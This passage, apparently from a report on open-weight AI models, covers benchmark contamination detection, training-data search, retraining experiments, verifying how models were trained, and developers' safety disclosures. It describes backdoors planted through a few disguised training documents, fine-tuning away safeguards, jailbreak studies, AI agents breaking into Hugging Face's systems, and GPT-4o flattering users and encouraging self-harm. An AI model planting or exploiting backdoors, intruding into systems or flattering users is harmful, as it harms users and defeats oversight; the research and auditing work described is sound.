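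Another way to look for contamination without the training data is to compare a model's scores on old and new questions. OpenAI had reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on CodeForces, but an outsider found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Testers can also check whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to a question's wording, or to the order in which the benchmark lists its questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that such methods often need a question to have appeared many times in training, and that a developer could train its model not to reveal what it was trained on.

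These methods are even less reliable for reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained such models on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, then checked whether ten detection methods could tell these questions from the other half. The training raised each model's average score by between 2.7 and 11.8 points. The detectors averaged an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

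The detectors failed because the models had become more confident on both halves, much as Olmo 3 improved on MuSR questions it hadn't seen. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated models at an earlier stage, and some detectors worked well at first. Later training on clean questions made the contamination harder to detect, but the scores stayed inflated. A detector's failure to find contamination in a finished reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that the model's scores are clean. Wang and colleagues want developers to release more checkpoints so that outsiders can test for contamination at each stage.

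### Personal, copyrighted and memorised text

People can use the same kind of index to look for a particular book, article or home address. In the Pile, Zhang and colleagues found a passage from a novel, song lyrics and several news reports, all because benchmarks had quoted them. An author could search for a distinctive sentence from each chapter of a book to see how much of it a developer had used. A lawyer could do the same, which is one reason developers hesitate to publish data. A failed search doesn't prove a text is absent, because the developer may have changed its formatting or kept only a translation.

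Searching training data can show people whether a developer has used their personal details, but it can also help strangers find those details. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make private, copyrighted or offensive text easier to find. Exact search rarely helps find text planted to change a model's behaviour, because the searcher usually doesn't know what wording to look for.

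Researchers also want to know whether a model is repeating text or writing something new. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, Liu and colleagues traced the line "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. The model also solved a problem from AIME 2024. OLMoTrace found one step of its solution, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in data from a later stage of training. An evaluator who saw only the answer might have given the model credit for working out that step itself.

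But the match doesn't prove that the model copied the calculation, which is standard and would probably appear in much the same form in any correct solution. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that it is true. Other methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but they need far too much computing power to use on trillions of tokens.

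*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to a larger set of answers, in which OLMo 2 32B reasons about moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data in any language. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its final decision. The decision is presumably the shortest part, so its share would be small anyway. The low overall overlap is better evidence than this breakdown that the model wasn't reciting moral arguments from its training data, although it could still have been paraphrasing them.

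### Reporting overlap without releasing the data

Closed developers could search their own training data and publish only the results. Zhang and colleagues propose that any developer reporting a score on a public benchmark should either release its training data or state how much of the benchmark that data contains and explain how it measured the overlap. They compare the idea to statisticians publishing confidence intervals with their results.

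The researchers looked at 30 developers' leading models with results published before September 2024. Nine developers met this standard, four of them because their training data was public: EleutherAI (Pythia), Ai2 (OLMo), Together (RedPajama-INCITE) and BigCode (StarCoder 2). The other five, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple, had published an analysis of the overlap or described how they filtered out test questions. Three of the nine met the standard only after the researchers contacted them.

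Developers could follow the proposal without exposing their data to competitors or lawyers, and those that already filter their data have done much of the work. Readers could use even a rough figure to tell which scores to distrust.

But readers would have to trust the figure. The developer chooses how long a match must be to count and which stages of training to search. It can truthfully report a low figure by using a method that misses paraphrases and translations. Zhang and colleagues note that methods can differ even between models from the same company, with no clear explanation. They tried to get developers to use shared scripts on the same benchmarks. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others had any reason to join.

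Even honest developers can miss test questions in their training data. Ai2 knew that outsiders could search its data, which gave it a strong reason to keep ZebraLogic out, but it still missed most of the puzzles. If Ai2 had published an overlap figure instead of the data, outsiders would have had little chance of finding the error. Alibaba's Qwen2 was among the five models with a published analysis or filtering method, and its successor, Qwen2.5, is the model that could complete over half of MATH-500. Alibaba's figures for Qwen2 may have been correct, but they didn't guarantee that Qwen2.5's training data would be free of test questions.

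Outsiders could catch some false figures. If a developer reported no overlap with a benchmark but its model could recite the questions, the report would be wrong. Detectors do badly on reasoning models, so for those an independent auditor could run a shared script on the developer's computers and publish the result. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the developer had provided all the training data.

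## Using training code and checkpoints to find causes and check the developer's account

A search of the training data can show that a model was trained on a test question or a certain book, but not how that affected the model. The final weights don't show this either, because they combine the effects of every document and setting. Comparing two finished models rarely helps, since most differ in data, size, design and training settings at once.

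To find out what one piece of data or one training choice did, researchers need either checkpoints from before and after it or a new training run with only that one thing changed. Retraining from the start requires the data, code and settings. Restarting partway also requires a checkpoint and the optimizer state, the training software's running record of how it has been adjusting the weights. Outsiders can use the same material to check whether the developer built the model the way it says it did, but this is much harder.

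### The Pythia experiments

EleutherAI built the Pythia models for research of this kind (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). They come in eight sizes, with two versions of each size. One version was trained on the Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and all eight sizes in a version were trained on the same text in the same order. The 154 checkpoints for each model are the untrained starting weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every 1,000 steps. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the exact text a model was trained on at any step.

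In one experiment, the team went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the last 7% of the run with the same text in the same order, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this with four sizes of model, and also repeated the last 21% of training for the 1.4-billion-weight model. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches occupations with the stereotypical pronoun, every retrained model chose that pronoun less often than the original had. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, went from choosing the stereotypical pronoun more often to choosing the opposite one more often. Scores on a general language test barely changed.

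Biderman and colleagues changed only the pronouns, so that change is the likely cause of the result. Comparing models trained on two different datasets would have left many other possible explanations. The measurement is less reliable, because WinoBias wasn't designed for this type of model and the team had to adapt it. Scores on a second bias test also fell after the change, but they fluctuated so much during training that the team couldn't tell whether the model's bias or the test was unstable.

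Other questions needed only the existing checkpoints and the data order. For each checkpoint, the team counted how often the names in a trivia question or the numbers in an arithmetic question had appeared in the training data up to that point. After about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions whose terms had appeared more often. Smaller models mostly showed no such pattern. This correlation doesn't prove that frequency caused the improvement, since questions about common things may also be easier, but the final weights alone could not have shown when the pattern began.

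The team also tested whether models memorise more of the text they process late in training. If they did, a developer could protect sensitive text by placing it early. The team gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages appeared at a nearly constant rate throughout the data, so moving sensitive text would not protect it.

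### Removing hazardous text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI and AISI used retraining to study whether an open model's safeguards are harder to fine-tune away if the model never processed hazardous material. They trained several models with the same design as the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia, each on 550 billion tokens. They left one model's data unfiltered and removed documents related to biological weapons from the others' data before training.

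Their software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The stricter filter removed all of them. A more selective filter, which the team applied only to the last 50 billion tokens, passed flagged documents to a small language model they had trained to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology. This filter removed about 5% of the documents at that stage, compared with 9% for the strict one. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

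The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related biology that isn't itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the models had to assess each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

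The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the removed material, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier researchers had usually defeated such safeguards within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the strongest of the added safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

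Filtering didn't stop a model from using hazardous information in the prompt. One of the safeguards added after training helped with that, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination held up when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. They expect getting good data to be the bigger obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also small, not trained as chatbots, and tested only on factual questions, so the results may not carry over to a large current model that can use tools.

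O'Brien and colleagues discuss three other studies from about the same time. Lee and colleagues got a similar result with models of up to 500 million weights. Maini and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, filtered out toxic and other harmful text instead, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. This would explain the different results, but nobody in these studies tested it directly.

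Publishing the filter can help people evade it. Zingg and colleagues count filtering among the few safeguards that still work once a model's weights are public, but they cite evidence that people who know how a filter works can write harmful text that gets past it. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the documents they had removed.

### The cost of repeating a run

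Few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model. Nomic reported that training its embedding model took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used about half as much processor time to repeat the pretraining of a language model with one billion weights. They also cite a project in which each run of a seven-billion-weight model took about 15,000 processor-hours. At the price Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, the runs compare roughly as follows:

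| Training run | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1 billion weights | 745 | $1,500 |
| Nomic's embedding model | 1,300 | $2,700 |
| Language model, 7 billion weights | 15,000 | $30,000 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |

The processors weren't all the same type, so only the large differences are meaningful. A university group could probably pay for any of the first three runs. Training Olmo 3 would cost about 1,000 times as much as training Nomic's model, and a failed attempt would cost the same again.

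Checkpoints let researchers run some experiments with much less computing power. Repeating the last 7% of a Pythia run takes about 7% of the computing power of the whole run. But a researcher studying the effect of something the model processed near the beginning still has to repeat almost the whole run.

### Why repeated runs don't match

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult even for people who can afford it. Chang and colleagues tried with DataDecide, a set of models for which Ai2 has published the data and code. The checkpoints came without the training settings, so the team reconstructed those settings from an old version of Ai2's scripts. They could not match the type of processor or the exact versions of some software.

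Their starting weights were identical to Ai2's. But when they trained three copies from the same starting point with the same settings, the copies differed after a single step, even the two trained on the same machine. The differences were tiny at first, but by step 100 they amounted to about 2% of the overall size of the weights.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of units that work at the same time, and it doesn't always combine the results in the same order. Each training step builds on the one before, so the small errors grow.

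The resulting models also behave differently. Chang and colleagues gave their repeated models the same safety training as the originals and tried 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. They measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts worked, where 1 means perfect agreement. Models built on the same pretraining run scored 0.985, compared with 0.844 for models from repeats of the same run and 0.814 for models from runs with different random starting weights and data orders. By this measure, an exact repeat was only slightly closer to the original than a fresh run on the same data.

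If a model retrained with one change behaves differently, the change may not be the cause, because a repeat without it might have differed just as much. Researchers can check by training several models of each kind, but that multiplies the cost. This problem affects the pronoun experiment less because most of the retrained models shared 93% of their training with the originals. In *Deep Ignorance*, the gap between chance-level scores and the unfiltered model's scores is probably too large to come from random variation between runs. Small differences between single runs are weaker evidence that a change had an effect.

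### Why publication isn't proof

Users of open-source software can rebuild a program from its published code and check that the result matches their download bit for bit, provided the developers have made the build process repeatable. Zingg and colleagues argue that users of a fully open language model have no practical equivalent. Repeating the training costs too much, and the new weights wouldn't match even if the developer were honest, so a mismatch proves nothing. A dishonest developer could train on undisclosed text, publish a clean dataset and blame any difference on rounding.

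Their second objection would stand even if the developer could prove that the published data produced the weights. The data might contain text that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors with only a few documents and found ways to disguise the planted text. Nobody can read trillions of tokens closely, and searches rarely find planted text. Inspecting the weights may not help either, because theorists have shown that some backdoors are impossible to detect even with full access to the model.

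If someone found a backdoor, the developer could say that a stranger had put the text that caused it on a website before the developer collected it. Zingg and colleagues also point out that developers of fully open models often train them on text from other models, which are usually less open. A model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training text, and the developer training it may not know about them.

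They compare what users have to trust in each case:

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | How the developer built the model, and that the service runs the advertised version | That the published data and code produced the weights, and that the data hides no backdoor | Little in principle, but in practice the build tools, outside components and quality of review |
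| What users can check | The model's answers | The answers, files, data, code and weights, and short stretches of training | The source code, and whether it produces the program |
| What a dishonest developer must do | Avoid suspicious behaviour and pass any required tests | The same, while also hiding the deception from people who search the data, code and weights | Hide malicious code from reviewers and automated tools |

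The software column describes a popular, well-reviewed project. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that serious flaws in open-source code have gone unnoticed for years. But a determined reviewer can follow what a program's code does, which no one can yet do with a model's billions of weights.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

The simplest check uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, users can confirm that they downloaded the original weights rather than an altered copy. This works for models of any size, but it doesn't show how the developer made the file.

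Hashes can also limit a developer's choices. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a hash of its dataset before training, then use random numbers from a public source to select which parts to train on and in what order. The developer could no longer choose exactly where planted text would go, so it might have to plant more, which would be easier to find. Outsiders would still need another method to confirm that the developer had trained on the selected text.

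Partial retraining gives some evidence of whether a developer used the training data it describes. An outsider starts from one checkpoint, trains on the text the developer says came next and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because of rounding, the two match only approximately, even if the developer's account is true. The comparison could expose a developer that had used a completely different dataset, but a few extra documents could easily go unnoticed.

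Jia and colleagues turned the idea into a formal procedure in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer keeps a record of the training run, and a verifier repeats parts of the run. The procedure relies on a convincing record being hard to invent for finished weights, because working backwards through training takes at least as much computation as the training itself. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that other researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little computation, and that nobody had found a practical way to apply the method to very large training runs.

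Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added two checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. First, the developer must commit in advance to the number that sets all the random choices in training. Second, a model does unusually well for a while on text it has just processed, and the verifier uses this to help show whether a given passage was in the data at that point. These checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning, but they give probabilities, not certainty. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) object in *OPEN-1B* that such checks could miss the few documents needed for a backdoor.

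In theory, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to avoid showing the verifier its data, which would suit closed developers. Such a proof shows mathematically that somebody carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private information used in it. But *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than a model's answer, because the proof must also cover every adjustment to the weights, the optimizer state and the random selection of data. Zingg and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive to be practical.

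### Making training repeatable

Another solution is to remove the rounding differences, so that an honest rerun of the training matches exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate with more digits than it needed, round the results and share its rounding decisions with the auditor. Results were identical across three types of graphics processor. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 with 117 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

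Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did this for a complete pretraining run in 2026. Their model, Open-1B, has 1.6 billion weights and processed 400 billion tokens. Gensyn's software always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the hardware. It calculates each random number from a fixed starting number and a position in the run, and feeds in the text in the same order however many processors are used. Gensyn published the dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

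An auditor can repeat any one of the 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer, such as a recent Mac. The computer does the work of Gensyn's 48 processors one after another and combines the results in the original order. If the developer was honest, the final hash matches. Repeating the whole run on one computer would take far too long, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps.

How much this proves depends on how many training steps outsiders check. If a developer had falsified 1% of the steps, 300 random checks would very probably find at least one of them. If it had falsified only one step, they would find it less than 0.4% of the time. For most of the Open-1B run, each step contained 1,152 passages of about 4,000 tokens, so one unchecked step could contain quite a lot of undisclosed text. The model might forget that text later in training, but outsiders would have to check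 every step to rule out undisclosed text completely.

Even a complete audit of Open-1B would show only that the published data produced the weights. Donaghy and colleagues say this makes it possible to detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. The audit wouldn't reveal a backdoor hidden in the published data, which is the second objection from Zingg and colleagues. It also covers only pretraining. Gensyn describes its central software library as proprietary, so auditors have to partly trust the company they are checking.

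Gensyn's method made training about five times slower than with standard software on the same machines, and at that rate Olmo 3 would have cost nearly $14 million. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn trained with less precise numbers, which made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, but OLMo had processed ten times as much text.

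Making fine-tuning repeatable adds less overhead. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports repeating all 2,100 tested steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, while increasing training time by about 9% to 13%. In a demonstration, the trainer faked one of 20 steps, and public random numbers determined which three to check. The check caught the fake, which was one of the three. Three steps chosen at random would include the fake only 15% of the time, so the demonstration shows that the check can catch a fake step when that step is selected, but not that checking three steps is enough.

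### Trusting the hardware instead

In attested training, the developer trains the model inside a part of the processor designed to prevent tampering. The hardware reports which code is running, and the training code adds hashes of the data and the finished weights. The hardware signs this report with a key certified by the manufacturer. Users can check the published files against the signed report without repeating any training.

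Users still have to trust the manufacturer and the security of its hardware. Zingg and colleagues say that researchers have shown this to work only for small models and fine-tuning, although newer graphics processors with built-in protection may soon allow larger runs. The public would benefit only if the model is fully open, because people need the data and code to compare with the report. A closed developer could show the report and the files to an auditor instead.

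### What partial checks can still catch

Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness makes developers more honest if users can rarely catch a lie, and they warn that openness may give a false sense of security. But their comparison shows that a fully open developer who lied would have more to conceal, and outsiders would have more places to find the lie.

Outsiders can check parts of a developer's account even though they cannot fully verify it. Chang and colleagues confirmed that Ai2's code produced the exact starting weights of the DataDecide models they examined, and that their own run used the same data order. These checks cover a small part of Ai2's account, but a false description of the starting weights or data order would have been hard to sustain. Outsiders also found test questions in K2 Think's training data, and found that datasets were missing from the K2 Horizon release, without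 any proof of how MBZUAI had trained the models.

Partial checks are probably best at exposing large falsehoods. A developer that secretly trained on a trillion extra tokens would have to either publish checkpoints that its stated data could not even roughly reproduce or fabricate a whole series of them. Careless mistakes are also easier to find, since nobody has tried to hide them. A developer that deliberately plants a small backdoor is much more likely to escape notice, and the backdoor could do serious harm if a government or a bank relied on the model.

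Inspectors with special access face the same problem. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government auditor could approve data and code that the developer never used. The auditor could ask for repeatable training like Gensyn's or for attested hardware, but nobody has yet shown that either works for a frontier model.

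## What open developers often leave out

A developer can publish a model's weights, data and code without having tested it for risks. Repeating a training step can help show how the developer built the model, but not which dangers it looked for, what it found or why it decided to release the model. Outsiders can run their own risk tests after the release, but by then anyone else can have the weights too, and a bad result comes too late to change the decision.

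### Two reviews of developers' safety testing

In May 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. In the review, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing test practices mostly suit closed models. A closed developer can test its whole service, filters included, because customers can't use the model without them. Users can remove safeguards from open weights, so tests of the model as released don't cover everything people can do with it. The review proposes four standards, PE1 to PE4, that take account of such differences. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

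The result is poor, but the reviewers wrote the standards themselves and published them after all 37 model families were out, so no developer had broken a rule it had agreed to. There is still no consensus on how to manage the risks of open weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

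For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) searched the technical reports and model cards of ten models for five safeguards that still matter once the weights are public: selecting training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing modified versions, releasing the model in stages, and making copies traceable. They chose the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a language model in 2025, and took each one's most downloaded model as of mid-October that year.

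Six of the ten described some safety-related data selection, though often briefly:

| Space given to safety-related data selection | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |

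Only OpenAI reported tests of modified versions, and no developer mentioned any of the other three safeguards. The team also checked six image and video generators and found only a mention of data selection for two of them.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't necessarily mean a developer did nothing. Developers may not use these methods, may use them without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, which is still an unsolved research problem. It is less convincing for tests of modified versions, since OpenAI showed in 2025 that a developer could run them before release.

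The review also leaves out any safety work that isn't specific to open weights, such as ordinary safety training, prompt-based tests, and the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released. DeepSeek-R1 has no mention in any of the five categories, yet Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek's own paper on the model when they warn that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get past the safeguards. The figure of six out of ten is generous, though, because a single sentence was enough to count. And some of the six described later safety training rather than the removal of hazardous text before pretraining, the step that did most to protect the models in EleutherAI's experiment with AISI.

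Missing detail makes it harder for other researchers to learn from these efforts. Filtering worked in EleutherAI's experiment, but OpenAI's researchers found that it had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say such results are hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed or how much computing power it used for filtering.

Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they aren't fully independent. But they use different samples and questions, and both found very little reporting on the risks specific to releasing weights.

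### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with it. The company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, to see whether it would reach "High", a danger level in the company's own rules. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that it didn't. The company also asked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any such fine-tuning.

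The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and explained to METR why it did not adopt the others. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR considered most urgent. One of these was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which scores had not already passed the baseline, so METR thought its results could determine whether a model counted as "High".

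OpenAI still set the danger level, ran the tests and made the final decision. But readers know what it tested and roughly how much outside advice it declined, and a well-funded group could repeat the fine-tuning on the same weights. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator thezvi contrasts this with Meta and DeepSeek, which he says have released open weights without visibly trying to find out what malicious fine-tuning could do.

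The most thorough report on an open model, gpt-oss, came from OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. OpenAI already had danger levels, safety staff and contacts with outside reviewers from its work on closed models. But it withheld the training data for gpt-oss, so outsiders know more about how OpenAI tested the model for danger than about what text it learned from.

### What fully open developers report

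None of the ten language models comes from EleutherAI, Ai2 or LLM360. There seems to be no similar count for developers of fully open models, and the evidence about them is patchy. EleutherAI's experiment with AISI included the kind of test missing from nine of the ten models, but the team built its models to study filtering, so the experiment is weak evidence of how EleutherAI documents an ordinary release. LLM360 supported its claim that K2-65B added no new risk with a reasonable argument rather than a test result.

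Publishing the training data partly makes up for these omissions. Outsiders can search Olmo 3's data for hazardous documents, whereas for Qwen3 they have at most three sentences from Alibaba to go on. But they can't learn from Olmo 3's data which risks Ai2's staff considered or what result would have made them withhold the model.

How much this matters depends on how capable the model is. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that outperform the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and simplified tests for those well below them. By that rule, a short safety section would be reasonable for Ai2's small Olmicro models but harder to justify for MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model.

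### Moonshot and Z.ai in 2026

Chinese developers have started to say more about risk. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model had scored 33%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

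Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a launch announcement but notes that it was not a technical report. Outsiders could not check the figures until the weights came out in November. They can now test the released model, but to check how much the filtering reduced its skill, they would also need the version that scored 90.5%. Nor can readers learn from a score what result would have stopped the release.

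Z.ai disclosed much less about GLM-5.2, one of the models in AISI's cyber tests. The nonprofit SaferAI tested how the model responded to requests for help with cyberattacks and potentially harmful biology. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

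Refusal is an imperfect measure of safety because security teams need a model that will discuss attacks. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Still, Z.ai could have explained why it thought a model that refused nothing was safe to release. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer questions from TechCrunch. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

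In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend that evaluators report a model's abilities, its behaviour and its developer's disclosures separately instead of merging them into one safety score. For example, GLM-5.2 was strong on abilities but weak on behaviour and disclosures, and an average would have hidden that difference.

Z.ai did more for its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework. Under the framework, developers should test the most dangerous version someone could make from the weights, give auditors full access, and retest a model after any important change to its data, training or tools.

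The framework is a set of recommendations, so it contains no test results for GLM-5.3. Developers following it would judge four factors together, with no separate pass mark for each: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope with the harm. Judging them together may be sensible, since they affect one another, but outsiders would find it hard to prove that a developer had judged them wrongly.

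### Why developers can't see how people use open models

The operator of a closed model can search its request records for patterns of abuse and suspend an account. A downloaded model runs on a computer the user owns or rents, and sends no record back to the developer. For many users this is a reason to choose an open model, since a hospital, for example, can process patients' records without sending them to another company.

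Download counts are a poor substitute for usage data. Casper and colleagues report more than three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, but a company's automated system may download the same file many times, and one downloaded copy may serve thousands of people. Download counts also don't show what people use the model for.

People also modify models and upload the results under new names. Researchers can compare the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other. But checking every pair among 2,000 models would take about two million comparisons, and Hugging Face hosts far more models than that. Current methods also have trouble with models that combine several parents. Developers can put a hidden marker in the weights to make copies easier to recognise, but ordinary changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make these markers undetectable.

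Tse and colleagues suggest gathering indirect evidence by watching for abuse of similar closed models, checking modified versions on public sites, and sharing incident reports. They say most oversight happens on hosting sites such as Hugging Face. But oversight there is limited, because modified copies often lack the original developer's rules on use.

Closed developers can read the requests a customer sends, but they may not know what the customer's product does with the answers. They still have records to search when someone reports harm. Developers of open weights usually don't, so if they have published no cases of misuse, that is very weak evidence that there haven't been any.

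### What happens when outsiders find a flaw

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and everyone who used the service got the change automatically.

OpenAI couldn't roll back every copy of gpt-oss. It could upload a corrected version, withdraw the old one and ask hosting companies to switch, but existing copies would keep working. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), no one can roll back every copy of an open-weight model or make sure that every copy gets a safety update.

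A fix therefore depends on thousands of separate decisions. A company that has fine-tuned the flawed version for its own product would have to repeat that work on the corrected version and retest the product, so it might put off the change. Companies also build many products on the same few open models, so one flaw can turn up in all of them. Tse and colleagues add that it isn't yet settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and the new version causes harm.

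A developer that releases its model's weights may still not welcome reports of flaws. Casper and colleagues say some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test safeguards in good faith, and some create legal or technical obstacles to this testing.

A developer cannot take back weights once it has released them, so the best time to find a flaw is before release. Staged access, as with GLM-5.3, lets outsiders look for flaws while the developer can still reconsider the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that openness also needs investment in public institutions, because even a well-intended release can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

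### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models reply that this overstates the danger of release, because people who want to cause harm already have other tools. They want critics to look at marginal risk, or how much a release raises or lowers a particular risk compared with what people could do without it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that openness should be assessed this way. OpenAI did so when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models, and LLM360's researchers did so when they pointed to Llama 3.

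It is reasonable to judge a model's risk by what it adds to existing models, but the result depends on which models are used for comparison. GLM-5.2 offered no hacking skill beyond what the best closed models had reached months earlier, but those models came with filters, logs and staff who could suspend an account. GLM-5.2 may have added a good deal compared with earlier open models, because people could now use those skills without being monitored. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to compare it only with closed models.

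Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each of ten successive releases makes some kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each release looks almost as safe as the last, but together they raise the success rate by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the total change periodically. They also say most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives, so developers often claim a low marginal risk without having measured it.

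A low marginal risk can justify releasing a model, but the developer should still disclose that risk. OpenAI made and published its comparison. Other developers could do the same, and it would take little work for a small model.

### Fixes from outside and closer scrutiny

Users of open models don't have to wait for the developer to fix a flaw. They can retrain the model, put a filter in front of it or switch to someone else's corrected version. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Customers of a closed model can add their own filters but can't repair the model itself.

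Outside fixes work best for accidents, because a hospital or a bank wants its model to behave well and will install them. They do much less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can leave them out. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models strengthen defenders too, and that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, and says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Defenders probably vary a lot in how quickly they can adapt, and one successful defence at a technology company is little evidence of how well hospitals can defend themselves.

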